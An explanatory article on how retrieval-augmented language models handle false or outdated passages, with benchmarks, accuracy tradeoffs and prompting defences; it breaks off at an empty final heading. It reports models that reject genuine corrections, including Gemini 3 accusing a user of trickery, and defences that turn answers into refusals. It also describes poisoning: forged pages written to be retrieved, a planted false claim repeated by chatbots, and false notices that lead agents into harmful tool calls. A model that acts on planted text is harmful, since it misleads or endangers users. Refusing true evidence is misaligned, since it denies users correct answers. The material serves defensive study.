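# Making language models weigh the credibility of their sources: training and inference methods

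## Unreliable evidence and the two mistakes a model can make with it

Large language models are trained on very large collections of text to predict which words come next, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write. A model can answer from what it learned in training or from text supplied with the question, such as a web page, a company manual or a user's own notes. The supplied text makes answers more current and more specific, but some of it is false, and a model that repeats whatever it is given will repeat the false parts too. Research on source credibility looks for ways to make a model discount unreliable text while still accepting text that corrects its errors.

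### Internal knowledge and context

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. What the model can answer from these numbers alone is its internal knowledge, which researchers often call parametric knowledge. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with contextual knowledge, which comes from the context, all the text that arrives with the question. The context includes the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents that a search brings in.

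A model's internal knowledge stops growing when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it does not cover a client's files or yesterday's news. A developer could train the model further on the missing material, but this requires access to the parameters, which many companies keep private, and it can damage the model's existing abilities. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. A RAG system searches a collection or the web for passages and adds them to the model's context for it to use in its answer.

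Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. Each question then goes through four steps.

1. Retrieve. A program called a retriever finds candidate passages. Sparse retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrieval turns the question and each passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the vectors, so that a passage can match even when its wording differs. Many systems run both.
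2. Rank. A slower program, the reranker, scores each candidate against the question more carefully, and the system keeps the best few.
3. Concatenate. The system joins the instruction, the question and the chosen passages into one long text.
4. Generate. The model reads that text and writes an answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write the last two steps as r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ), where i is the instruction, q the question, p₁ to pₖ the passages, r the response, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. In their example, the question asks for the name of the highest mountain, and one passage gives Mount Everest as the highest above sea level. The formula does not mark any passage as more trustworthy than another. Some systems, such as the pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also pass along each passage's source, web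 address and date, but the model receives these details as more text in the same input.

In newer, agentic systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The passages it retrieves still go into the context, so a false page found in one search can affect everything the model does afterwards, including what it searches for next.

### Four kinds of bad passage

Suppose a user asks who runs Norvane Pumps, a fictional company where Piotr Lang replaced Ana Ruiz as chief executive last spring. The retriever could return several kinds of unhelpful text.

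A page on how to service a Norvane pump is irrelevant to the question, and researchers call such a passage a distractor. It contradicts nothing, but it takes up room in the context and can lead the model away from the right answer. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists such noise among the main causes of RAG errors.

A company profile from two years ago that names Ruiz as chief executive is outdated. It was accurate when written, and only its date reveals the problem. Pan and colleagues note that because models learn from historical text, an outdated passage will often match the model's internal knowledge, in which case both are wrong.

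An honestly mistaken passage might be a forum post whose writer has confused Norvane with another firm. Such errors are common enough that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could build a test set from them in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* They collected Reddit posts containing real factual mistakes, wrote a multiple-choice question around each one, and had people check that the post led to a wrong answer.

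The remaining possibility is a forged press release that names someone else. Unlike someone who makes an honest error, a forger can make the false claim more likely to be found and believed by wording the page to match likely questions, copying the style of a reputable outlet, and publishing the claim in several places.

In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, set out to fool AI models with a harmless false claim. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website that gave a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited a made-up South Dakota championship. Newser reports that within a day Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Presumably nothing in the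 training data ranked journalists this way, so the models had no knowledge of their own to check the page against.

When the model has internal knowledge of the subject, a bad passage often produces a knowledge conflict, in which the context and that knowledge give different answers, or two passages in the context do. Correct passages can also conflict with the model's knowledge when they contain newer information, which *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies as a common cause of conflict between context and memory.

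### The two mistakes

A user asks a model which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. With no context, the model correctly answers "Jupiter". But when a search returns a page falsely claiming that Saturn turns once every nine hours, faster than any other planet, the model answers "Saturn" instead.

In another case, a model's training data end in 2024 and a user asks it who runs Norvane Pumps. The search returns the company's genuine announcement of Lang's appointment. The model answers that Ruiz is the chief executive and adds that the announcement appears to be an error. The model has rejected a legitimate correction, meaning true context that contradicts a wrong or outdated answer the model would otherwise give.

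Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, ran into this second problem in November 2025 while testing Gemini 3, a Google model with training data only through 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at first, and its replies rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. When he offered proof, the replies dismissed it as fake images and engineered search results, according to VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause*. The model gave the right year once it had access to live information. The same suspicion would have been sound if the evidence had been forged, since fake images and doctored search results do exist.

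One model can make both mistakes. Xie et al. (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that the models of that time readily followed outside evidence that contradicted their internal knowledge if it was coherent and convincing. But when the context held evidence on both sides, the same models strongly favoured the side that matched what they had learned in training.

### Why curing one mistake tends to cause the other

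The forged press release and the genuine one could match word for word. In both cases the model has "Ruiz" in its internal knowledge and "Lang" in its context, and the disagreement alone doesn't indicate which is right.

Suppose a passage contradicts a model's internal answer in 200 cases. In 100 of them the passage is false and the internal answer is correct. In the other 100 the passage is true and the internal answer is out of date. A model that always follows the passage gets only the true-passage cases right, and one that never follows it gets only the false-passage cases right. A model that follows the passage 70% of the time, regardless of whether it is true, gets about 70 of the true-passage cases and 30 of the false-passage cases right. The expected total is 100 out of 200 however often the model follows the passage. A warning or a round of training that only makes the model more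 suspicious therefore replaces errors from accepting false passages with about as many errors from rejecting true ones.

The proportion of true and false passages also matters. If the passage is true in 95 of every 100 conflicts, a model that always follows the context will be right 95 times, and making it more suspicious of all passages alike won't improve that score. This partly explains why developers are content to let RAG systems trust what they retrieve, and why a defence can do very well in a test made up entirely of false passages and then make a working system worse.

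Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* that the usual tests give top marks to a model that ignores all context, because they compare only questions with no added text and questions with a misleading hint. They propose aiming for selective trust, which means rejecting misleading context, benefiting from correct context and ignoring irrelevant context, without losing accuracy on questions that come with no context. Huang and colleagues set a similar target, which they call situated faithfulness. Their ideal model keeps its internal answer when that answer is right or the outside text is unreliable, and defers to the outside text when the model is uncertain or the evidence is convincing.

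Much of the earlier work addressed only one of the two mistakes. The remedies for conflicts between context and memory in the survey by Xu and colleagues include one group meant to keep a model faithful to its context and another meant to help it reject misinformation and stay faithful to its memory. Both groups require knowing in advance whether the context or the memory is right.

To do better than the fixed total of 100, a model needs information that separates the two cases, such as the passage's date or publisher, agreement among independent passages, or the model's own degree of confidence. The type of fact also helps. Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between context and memory to two main causes, outdated training data and misinformation, and they associate misinformation particularly with facts that do not change over time. A page that contradicts the model about Jupiter's rotation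 therefore deserves more suspicion than one that contradicts it about a company's chief executive, who may have been replaced since the model was trained.

### Why relevance ranking does not protect against falsehood

The ranking step does not remove false passages, because it scores relevance, which is how well a passage matches the question. It does not score credibility, which is how far the passage deserves to be believed given its source, date and content. A false answer is usually just as relevant as a true one.

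Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, found that truth counts for little in these scores. They compared 12 retrievers and rerankers, which other developers had built by further training ordinary language models, with their parent models. Each test item gave a factual sentence and four possible continuations, one true and three with a small error. For example, in an item about the Telegraph Act, a title for British laws, the true continuation said that the draft law went through Parliament as a "Telegraph Bill", and a false one changed only the name, to "Wireless Bill". The parent models typically chose correctly 60–70% of the time, while the retrievers mostly managed 25–35%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The rerankers did better in some cases but stayed well below their parents.

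Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since Wu and colleagues judged the parent models by the probability each assigns to the whole text, and the retrievers by how similar each continuation is to the opening. For a RAG system, the comparison with the parent matters less than the retrievers' own near-chance result. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reword the true continuations to resemble the opening less while keeping their meaning. On questions that one retriever and one reranker had previously got right, accuracy fell to around 30%. A true passage can thus rank below a false one whose wording is closer to the query, and someone who writes a false passage on purpose can choose such wording.

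Retrievers can favour outdated answers too. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, paired sentences that differed only in the answer, with the recorded answer in one and a substitute of the same type in the other. They then estimated how strongly each retriever's underlying language model favoured the recorded answer. In all eight retrievers, the stronger that preference, the higher the sentence with the recorded answer scored relative to the other, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence with the recorded answer described the wrong relationship. The test used short template sentences with single-word answers, so the size of the effect on real web pages is uncertain. If the effect carries over, a retriever could rank the old profile that names Ruiz above the announcement that names Lang,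 and the legitimate correction would never reach the model's context.

Relevance also strongly influenced the models that read the passages. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models of that time pairs of real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding one line to a page stating that it was about the question made a model noticeably more likely to side with that page. Scientific references, which human readers tend to value, had a neutral or negative effect. The experiment did not test whether the models could use a page's origin, because Wan and colleagues withheld web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the supplied text.

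### Where one can intervene

A developer can first intervene before the passages reach the model, by scoring sources for reliability, dropping weak or stale passages, or adding the date and publisher to those that remain. The developer can also leave the passages alone and change the instructions around them in the prompt, for instance by adding a forewarning that the text may be false.

Other methods act while the model is producing its answer. One asks the model for a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, so that it can first compare the passage with its internal knowledge. Another changes the concatenation step, which puts all the passages in one input. Xiang and colleagues point out that a single malicious passage in that input can control the response, so they have the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combine the answers.

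The remaining methods change the model itself through training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The developer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and training adjusts the parameters to make those outputs more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is fine-tuning on pairs of responses to the same input, one marked better than the other. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds more frequent. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

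The methods available depend on how much access someone has to the model. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet can filter passages, rewrite the prompt and combine separate answers, but can usually retrain the model only in ways its owner offers. Methods that adjust the probability of each next word need access to those probabilities, which some services don't provide.

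## Measuring resistance to false evidence and acceptance of corrections

A method that makes a model better at resisting false evidence can make it worse at accepting corrections, or the reverse, so a developer has to measure both on the same questions. Developers usually ask each question with no context, with a passage that supports the right answer, and with a passage that supports a wrong one. The share of right answers with no context is called closed-book accuracy. It matters because a false passage can only hurt on questions the model would otherwise answer correctly, and a true passage can only help on the rest.

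### Two accuracies and their average

Huang and colleagues ran this test on six sets of questions. For three of the sets, they took correct passages from websites and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one so that it led to a wrong answer. They measured the share of questions the model answered correctly when the passage was right (accuracy with true context) and when it was wrong (accuracy with false context). Their overall score for situated faithfulness is the average of the two.

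Even a model that judges every passage correctly can score at most (100% + closed-book accuracy) / 2 on that average. With true passages, it could get every question right, because each passage contains the answer. With false passages, it has to answer from its internal knowledge, so it can do no better than its closed-book accuracy.

The table shows their results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on FreshQA, a set that includes questions whose answers change over time. The model's closed-book accuracy was 53.0%, so the ceiling is 76.5%. "Direct use" means telling the model to answer with the help of the passage. The reasoning prompt has it weigh the passage against its own answer in writing.

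| Approach | True context | False context | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always trust the passage | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Always trust yourself | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Direct use | 96.3 | 2.3 | 49.3 |
| Reasoning prompt | 82.7 | 47.0 | 64.9 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 53.0 | 76.5 |

Direct use scores slightly below both fixed policies in the top rows. It is nearly equivalent to always trusting the passage, with a few reading errors added. The reasoning prompt closes about half the gap between always trusting the model's own answer and the ceiling, but loses 13.6 points of accuracy on true passages.

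A model's accuracy without context is a good but slightly imperfect ceiling on its accuracy with false passages. On ClashEval, a set of questions with altered passages, GPT-4o mini got 20.0% right with no context and 25.3% right with false passages under one of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried. Perhaps a false passage can still help the model find the right answer, for example by showing what kind of answer is expected.

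### How many passages must be false before caution pays

Averaging the two accuracies amounts to assuming that half of all passages are false. Most collections are presumably a good deal cleaner than that, so a developer should put in a realistic share. If f is the share of passages that are false, then

overall accuracy = (1 − f) × accuracy with true context + f × accuracy with false context.

On the FreshQA figures, if a fraction f of passages is false, accuracy is 96.3 − 94.0f percent with direct use and 82.7 − 35.7f percent with the reasoning prompt. Direct use is therefore more accurate unless more than about 23% of passages are false. When 5% are false, direct use gets 91.6% of questions right and the reasoning prompt 80.9%. Always answering from the model's own knowledge beats direct use only when more than about 46% of passages are false.

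A defence's break-even share of false passages is the accuracy it loses on true passages divided by the sum of that loss and its gain on false ones. This share varies a lot with the questions. On TriviaQA, a trivia set where GPT-4o mini's closed-book accuracy was 81.7%, the same reasoning prompt lost 3.7 points and gained 59.0, so it breaks even at about 6%. On ClashEval it lost 3.3 and gained only 5.0, so it breaks even at about 40%. Generally, the less a model knows about a subject, the more of its passages have to be false before a defence improves overall accuracy, because the model has little knowledge of its own to use instead.

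The calculation weights all errors equally. If repeating a falsehood does twice the harm of missing a truth, the FreshQA break-even falls from 23% to about 13%. The calculation also assumes that the false passages a system receives in use are about as convincing as those in the test, and this assumption is the hardest to check.

### Attack success rate

Many studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which misleading text produces the failure being tested. The rate depends on which cases the researchers include and what they count as a failure, so two studies can use the same term for quite different measures.

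The most common version of the attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when misleading text is added. Sun and colleagues use it in MIST, a benchmark that tests each of 1,000 questions with no context, a misleading hint, a correct hint and an irrelevant hint. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 94.5% of the questions correctly with no context and 62.5% with misleading hints, a drop of 32 points. Its attack success rate was 35.0%, or about 331 of the 945 questions it had answered correctly. The drop in accuracy was smaller, at 320 questions, because about 11 questions that the model had missed with no context were answered correctly with the misleading hint.

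For a model that knows little, the drop in accuracy in percentage points is much smaller than the share of its right answers that it gives up. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, argued with models for three rounds, pushing for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. On professional-level exam questions, misleading arguments cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 37.38% to 1.25%. The drop is 36 points, but the model gave up nearly 97% of its right answers.

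A targeted rate counts only the answers that change to the falsehood the researchers planted. On *MedMisBench*, a set of medical questions (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 51.5% of right answers flipped and the targeted rate was 45.4%, so most flips came from models adopting the false claim.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) also measures how often a model gives the planted answer, but it includes questions the model could not answer unaided and counts refusals separately. When Lai and Huang told Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, to check passages about recent events before answering, the share of planted answers (the attack success rate) fell from 71.6% to 60.9%. Of the 247 responses that stopped repeating the falsehood, 243 became refusals and four became right answers. Accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. The attack success rate alone would have missed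 both the added refusals and this loss of accuracy.

False evidence can lead a model that acts on a user's behalf to take a harmful action. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 196 false notices, written for the study, that ask for things like payments or login details. It measures how often a model makes the harmful tool call (an instruction that software then carries out).

### Telling better judgement from blanket suspicion

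A defence may lower the attack success rate by making the model better at recognising falsehoods or by making it harder to convince of anything. Signal-detection theory, from the psychology of perception, distinguishes discrimination, which is how well a judge tells true items from false ones, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the judge requires before accepting an item.

Suppose a model rates notices for credibility from 1 to 7 and accepts any that score 4 or more. It gives three genuine notices 7, 5 and 4, and three false ones 6, 3 and 2. The genuine notice has the higher rating in 7 of the 9 possible genuine-false pairs. That share, 0.78, is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of genuine notices accepted against the share of false notices accepted as the cutoff changes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means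 the model rates every genuine notice above every false one.

If a warning in the prompt lowered every rating by one point, the average rating of the false notices would fall from 3.7 to 2.7. The AUC would stay at 0.78, because the notices would still be ranked in the same order. The model would still accept one false notice, now rated 5, and would reject a genuine one that it used to accept.

If there are no ratings, only decisions to accept or reject, the same split comes from two rates. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, H is the hit rate, here the share of true corrections accepted, and FA is the false-alarm rate, here the share of false ones accepted. Then

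d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means more suspicion, and a negative c means a judge who leans towards accepting.

Tan and colleagues published both rates on their exam questions, and the last two columns below follow from the formulas.

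| Model | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.32 | 51.08 | 1.02 | −0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.41 | 71.28 | 1.24 | −1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.74 | 96.65 | 0.41 | −2.03 |

GPT-4o mini's d′ is no lower than GPT-4o's, although it looks much more gullible when judged by abandoned answers alone. It gave way more often to both false arguments and true corrections, so it might only need to be made slightly more suspicious. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every argument, true or false, and making it more suspicious would mostly cause it to reject true corrections. These values are rough because each model faced corrections on a different set of questions, the ones it had got wrong, and because z changes quickly as a rate nears 100%. The gap between the two OpenAI models should therefore not be treated as a ranking.

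Neither average accuracy nor AUC shows where a model's criterion lies. In an example from Dong and colleagues' study of when models should use a tool, two models had average accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 across cases that did and did not call for one. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, whether or not it was needed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with the same AUC can likewise have very different criteria and need different remedies.

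Kanaan and colleagues found that some defences move only the criterion. They had Llama-3.1-8B rate stories generated by other models alongside genuine public information, with and without a warning message that included examples of misinformation. Messages with generated examples moved c towards suspicion by about 0.3 but changed the AUC by less than 0.005 from its starting value of 0.672. An unrelated message did the same. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a general instruction to be sceptical raised the AUC by 0.094, so a short instruction can sometimes improve discrimination too. It is less clear what the models were discriminating, because most of the generated stories were not misinformation, although they were meant to be. Two people checked 150 of them and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false.

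Something similar happened in research on Bad News, an online game meant to teach people to spot the tricks of fake news by having them play a producer of it. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, studies that separate discrimination from bias usually find that the game makes players more inclined to call any headline false, without making them better at telling true from fake. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds that the same shift in bias can look like a benefit or like no effect, depending on how believable the true and false items were before the game. The same must hold for models, which is a good reason to distrust a single score from a single set of passages.

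### Controls

A test needs true passages that match the false ones in everything except their truth. If the true passages come from an encyclopaedia and the false ones from a language model, a model can score well by reacting to the style. Lai and Huang had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, write all the passages for a question, at the same length and in the same news style. Software then checked that each true passage contained the right answer and each false one contained only the planted answer. Lai and Huang also included a passage on the same subject that doesn't answer the question, to test whether a model will report that the evidence is missing. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation.

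Defences that add text to the prompt need a comparison with neutral text of the same length. In the rating experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, an unrelated message lowered the ratings that Google's Gemma-2-27B gave to generated stories by 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. Without that control, a researcher could easily have attributed the whole effect to the warning. The unrelated message lowered the ratings of genuine information more, by 0.30, so the model separated the two less well than before.

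Evaluating a fine-tuned defence requires a control model that gets the same amount of training without the defence. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, and trained a control on the genuine ones only. Before this training, the model carried out 77.5% of the harmful requests in a set of real attacks. The control carried out 97.2% and the defended model 27.3%. Training on genuine notices had made the model more obedient, so comparing the defended model with the untrained one would understate the effect of the false examples. In these trials the model had to rate each notice before acting, which itself changes behaviour.

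The falsehoods should include some that people wrote. Generated ones are easy to produce and match, but they may be unlike what a system meets in use, and, as the audit showed, they may not be false. The mistaken Reddit posts that Huang and colleagues collected are one source of human errors. GPT-4o mini had similar closed-book accuracies on that set and on TriviaQA, 80.7% and 81.7%. Under direct use, it kept 12.5% right when it read the mistaken posts and 12.3% when it read generated falsehoods, so ordinary human errors misled it about as badly. Simple synthetic material can also make a method look better than it is. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of changing how much models rely on context, across 11 models, and many of these methods did better on simple invented facts than on realistic questions.

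Tests that use well-known human falsehoods may partly measure whether the model recognizes them. Llama-3.1-8B rated credible news 2.18 points higher than claims that fact-checkers had already rejected, but it rated genuine information only 0.38 points higher than the generated stories. Kanaan and colleagues suspect that recognition explains part of the difference, since the model's training data may have included those claims or their rebuttals.

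That is why a test also needs questions outside the model's knowledge. Lai and Huang asked about events from before and after the models' training data ended. Closed-book accuracy on the later events was between 1.3% and 10.0%. They told the models that the passage might be wrong, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still repeated the planted answer on 42.7% of the older questions and 92.0% of the newer ones, so a defence that looks strong on familiar facts may not help at all with news.

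However, the 92.0% does not measure how well a model judges sources. These passages name no source and match in style and length, so a model that has never heard of an event cannot tell the true version from the false one. Accepting both is then as reasonable as rejecting both, and GPT-5.1 did answer 86.9% of the newer questions correctly when the passage was true. Testing source judgment rather than recall of facts would require passages with different publishers or dates.

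### Benchmarks that score both sides

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measure resistance and acceptance together. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriState-Bench, which sorts the questions separately for each model. It asks the model about each fact in three different wordings, without context. Facts the model gets right all three times count as known, facts it misses all three times count as unknown, and the rest are dropped. The benchmark then pairs each known fact with a false passage to test resistance and, separately, with a true one to check that a passage that agrees with the model does no harm. It pairs each unknown fact with a true passage to test correction. Lai and Huang rely on a single closed-book answer, which takes less compute to repeat for each new model but counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

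| Test | Material | Resistance | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureBench (Lai and Huang) | 3,629 questions on dated news events | Planted answers repeated | Accuracy with true passages |
| MIST (Sun and colleagues) | 1,000 knowledge and reasoning questions | Right answers flipped by a misleading hint | Accuracy with correct hints |
| TriState-Bench (Jiang and colleagues) | 6,471 facts, sampled for each model | Accuracy on known facts with false passages | Accuracy on unknown facts with true passages |
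| DuET-PD (Tan and colleagues) | 2,246 multiple-choice questions, three rounds of argument | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
| False notices (Kanaan and colleagues) | 196 pairs of false and genuine notices | Harmful actions taken | Genuine requests carried out |

The sorting matters more as models improve. On MIST, three leading models from the first half of 2026 look very good at both resisting misleading hints and accepting correct ones. Misleading hints flipped 10.5% of right answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three scored about 98% or more with correct hints. But GPT-5.5 already got 96.0% right with no hint, so only about 40 questions in 1,000 could test whether it accepts corrections, and correct hints added a net 25 right answers. Its acceptance looks close to perfect in the overall score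 but much less so on those few questions. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the correction rate only on questions the model had got wrong.

Finally, scores are comparable across benchmarks only if the benchmarks define success the same way. Hagström and colleagues award a point when the model follows a relevant passage, even one they altered to contradict what the model learned in training. This suits a system whose documents are reliable and newer than the model, but a method built to resist falsehoods would lose points for rejecting the altered passages.

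## Prompting a model to question a source

The easiest way to make a model more careful with a passage is to change the instructions around it, and a developer can undo the change if it does harm. Huang and colleagues tested two families of such methods on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, all released in 2024. In self-guided confidence reasoning, the model weighs the passage against what it learned in training. In rule-based confidence reasoning, the model supplies only answers and confidence scores, and a fixed rule chooses between the answers.

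The six question sets cover trivia, real search queries, facts about famous and obscure subjects, facts that change over time, altered passages from several fields, and the mistaken Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues used 176 test questions from the Reddit set and 300 from each of the others.

### Adding a warning

The implicit version of self-guided reasoning changes the direct-use prompt in two ways. It warns that the document may not be trustworthy and asks the model to judge the document's reliability, then give the best answer it can from that judgement and its own knowledge. It also puts the question before the passage instead of after it. The model replies with only the answer and does not write out any weighing it does.

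Whether the question comes before or after the passage matters a good deal. In a pilot with false passages, GPT-4o mini got 33.3% of TriviaQA questions right when the passage came first and 48.0% when the question came first. On the Reddit set, the same change raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 78.8%. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model relies more on its prior knowledge when the question comes first. Because the pilot had no true passages, it can't show whether the new order improved the model's judgement or only made it less likely to accept any passage, true or false.

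### Writing out both answers

The explicit version takes three calls to the model.

1. The model answers the question from memory, with no passage.
2. A separate prompt asks for the answer that the passage gives.
3. A last prompt contains the question, the passage and both answers. The model writes down how it reached its own answer and how sure it is, checks the passage against the facts it has just recalled, and chooses.

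The last prompt also includes three solved examples. In two of them, the model should reject the passage, as when a document gives London as the capital of France. In the third, the model first guesses that a Frenchman named Paul Caillaud was a football player, but it cannot recall any team he played for, so it accepts a detailed biography that describes him as a pharmacist and politician. This example shows that a model should defer to the passage when it has nothing to back up its first answer.

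### Leaving the choice to a rule

The rule-based methods start with the same two answers, one from memory and one from the passage. They differ in the confidence signal and in the rule:

- Internal evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true. If it says yes, the system keeps that answer, and otherwise it takes the passage's.
- Context evaluation asks whether the passage is correct and follows it if the model says yes.
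- The internal threshold uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer as it wrote it. Above a cutoff, such as 0.5, the system keeps the answer.
- The context threshold applies the same test to the answer taken from the passage.
- Token probability correction compares the two probabilities and takes the answer with the higher one.

Suppose a model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.9 and "Ruiz" a probability of 0.4. Using the internal threshold with a cutoff of 0.5, it would keep Jupiter despite the false page about Saturn and accept Lang as the new head of Norvane Pumps. If it had given "Ruiz" a probability of 0.8, it would have rejected the genuine announcement, however credible, because the rule doesn't take the passage into account.

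### What each method gains and loses

The table averages the results over the six question sets. The last column gives the share of false passages at which each method breaks even with direct use.

| Model | Method | True context | False context | Average | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Direct use | 93.3 | 10.1 | 51.7 | |
| GPT-4o mini | Implicit prompt | 91.6 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 5% |
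| GPT-4o mini | Explicit prompt | 87.1 | 51.9 | 69.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | Internal threshold | 81.4 | 52.5 | 66.9 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct use | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 | |
| Llama-3-8B | Implicit prompt | 86.4 | 25.0 | 55.7 | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | Explicit prompt | 79.5 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | Internal threshold | 74.1 | 43.3 | 58.7 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Direct use | 92.6 | 15.2 | 53.9 | |
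| GPT-4o | Internal threshold | 82.6 | 66.0 | 74.3 | 16% |

On GPT-4o, self-guided prompting did better still, beating direct use by 24.2 points, which puts the average at about 78.

Ranking the methods by their average favors those that make the model more suspicious. On GPT-4o mini, the explicit prompt is slightly ahead on average. But the implicit prompt loses only 1.7 points with true passages, compared with 6.3 for the explicit prompt, and is more accurate unless more than about 44% of passages are false. It also needs one call instead of three. On Llama-3-8B, the internal threshold has the best average by three points, but the implicit prompt is more accurate when fewer than about 40% of passages are false. When fewer than a quarter are false, direct use beats all three methods on that model.

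The averages also hide large differences between question sets. On ClashEval, where GPT-4o answers only 39.0% of the questions correctly without a passage, the internal threshold raised its accuracy with false passages from 24.7% to 40.6% but cut its accuracy with true ones from 84.7% to 61.6%. At those rates, the threshold lowers overall accuracy even when half the passages are false.

Llama-3-8B gained little from writing out its reasoning, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its weak reasoning ability. One of their examples asks which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years. Under the explicit prompt, the model correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. But it then wrote that it had no information about him in any other city, remarked on how specific the false document was, and answered "Philadelphia". The solved example about Caillaud may have encouraged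 this, since it also favors a detailed document when the model's memory has a gap. Huang and colleagues got much better results by training the same model on this kind of reasoning with DPO, a method discussed later.

### Why a model judges its own answers better than a passage

The internal threshold did far better than the context threshold on all three models. On GPT-4o mini, for example, it scored 66.9 against 53.2. Huang and colleagues traced the gap to the confidence scores. They computed an AUC for each score, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Across the three models and six question sets, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.87 for answers from memory, but between 0.42 and 0.64, roughly chance, for answers taken from a passage.

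The likely reason is that the two probabilities measure different things. When a model answers from memory, a high probability tends to mean that its training text supported the answer clearly and often. When it answers from a passage, a high probability mostly means that the passage states the answer plainly, which a false passage can do as well as a true one.

If this is right, a model should judge passages better when the question forces it to consult what it knows, and it does. Context evaluation, which asks whether the passage is correct, averaged 63.5 on GPT-4o mini and 72.4 on GPT-4o, about ten points above the context threshold on each. But the judgement still comes from the model's internal knowledge, so it doesn't help on subjects the model knows nothing about.

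*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), a study of false medical evidence, includes a softer form of the same check. A first prompt tells the model to act as a sceptical inspector and mark suspect claims using its general knowledge. A second prompt gives the marks and the evidence to the answering model, which can follow the marks or ignore them. But the inspector has to mark counter-intuitive claims as well as false ones, so it could also mark a surprising result from a sound clinical trial.

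Even the better signal needs adjusting for each kind of question, because no single internal threshold worked best on all six sets. Tuning the threshold on a small labelled sample, half of it with false passages, raised Llama-3-8B's score from 58.7 to 60.6 and GPT-4o mini's from 66.9 to 67.8. Better calibration, meaning confidence scores that match how often the answers are right, does not guarantee better choices. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Training a model to grade itself can also make it worse at recognising its correct answers. After such training, the share that Llama-3-8B recognised on the Reddit set fell from 85% to 13%.

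### Whether the gains hold up

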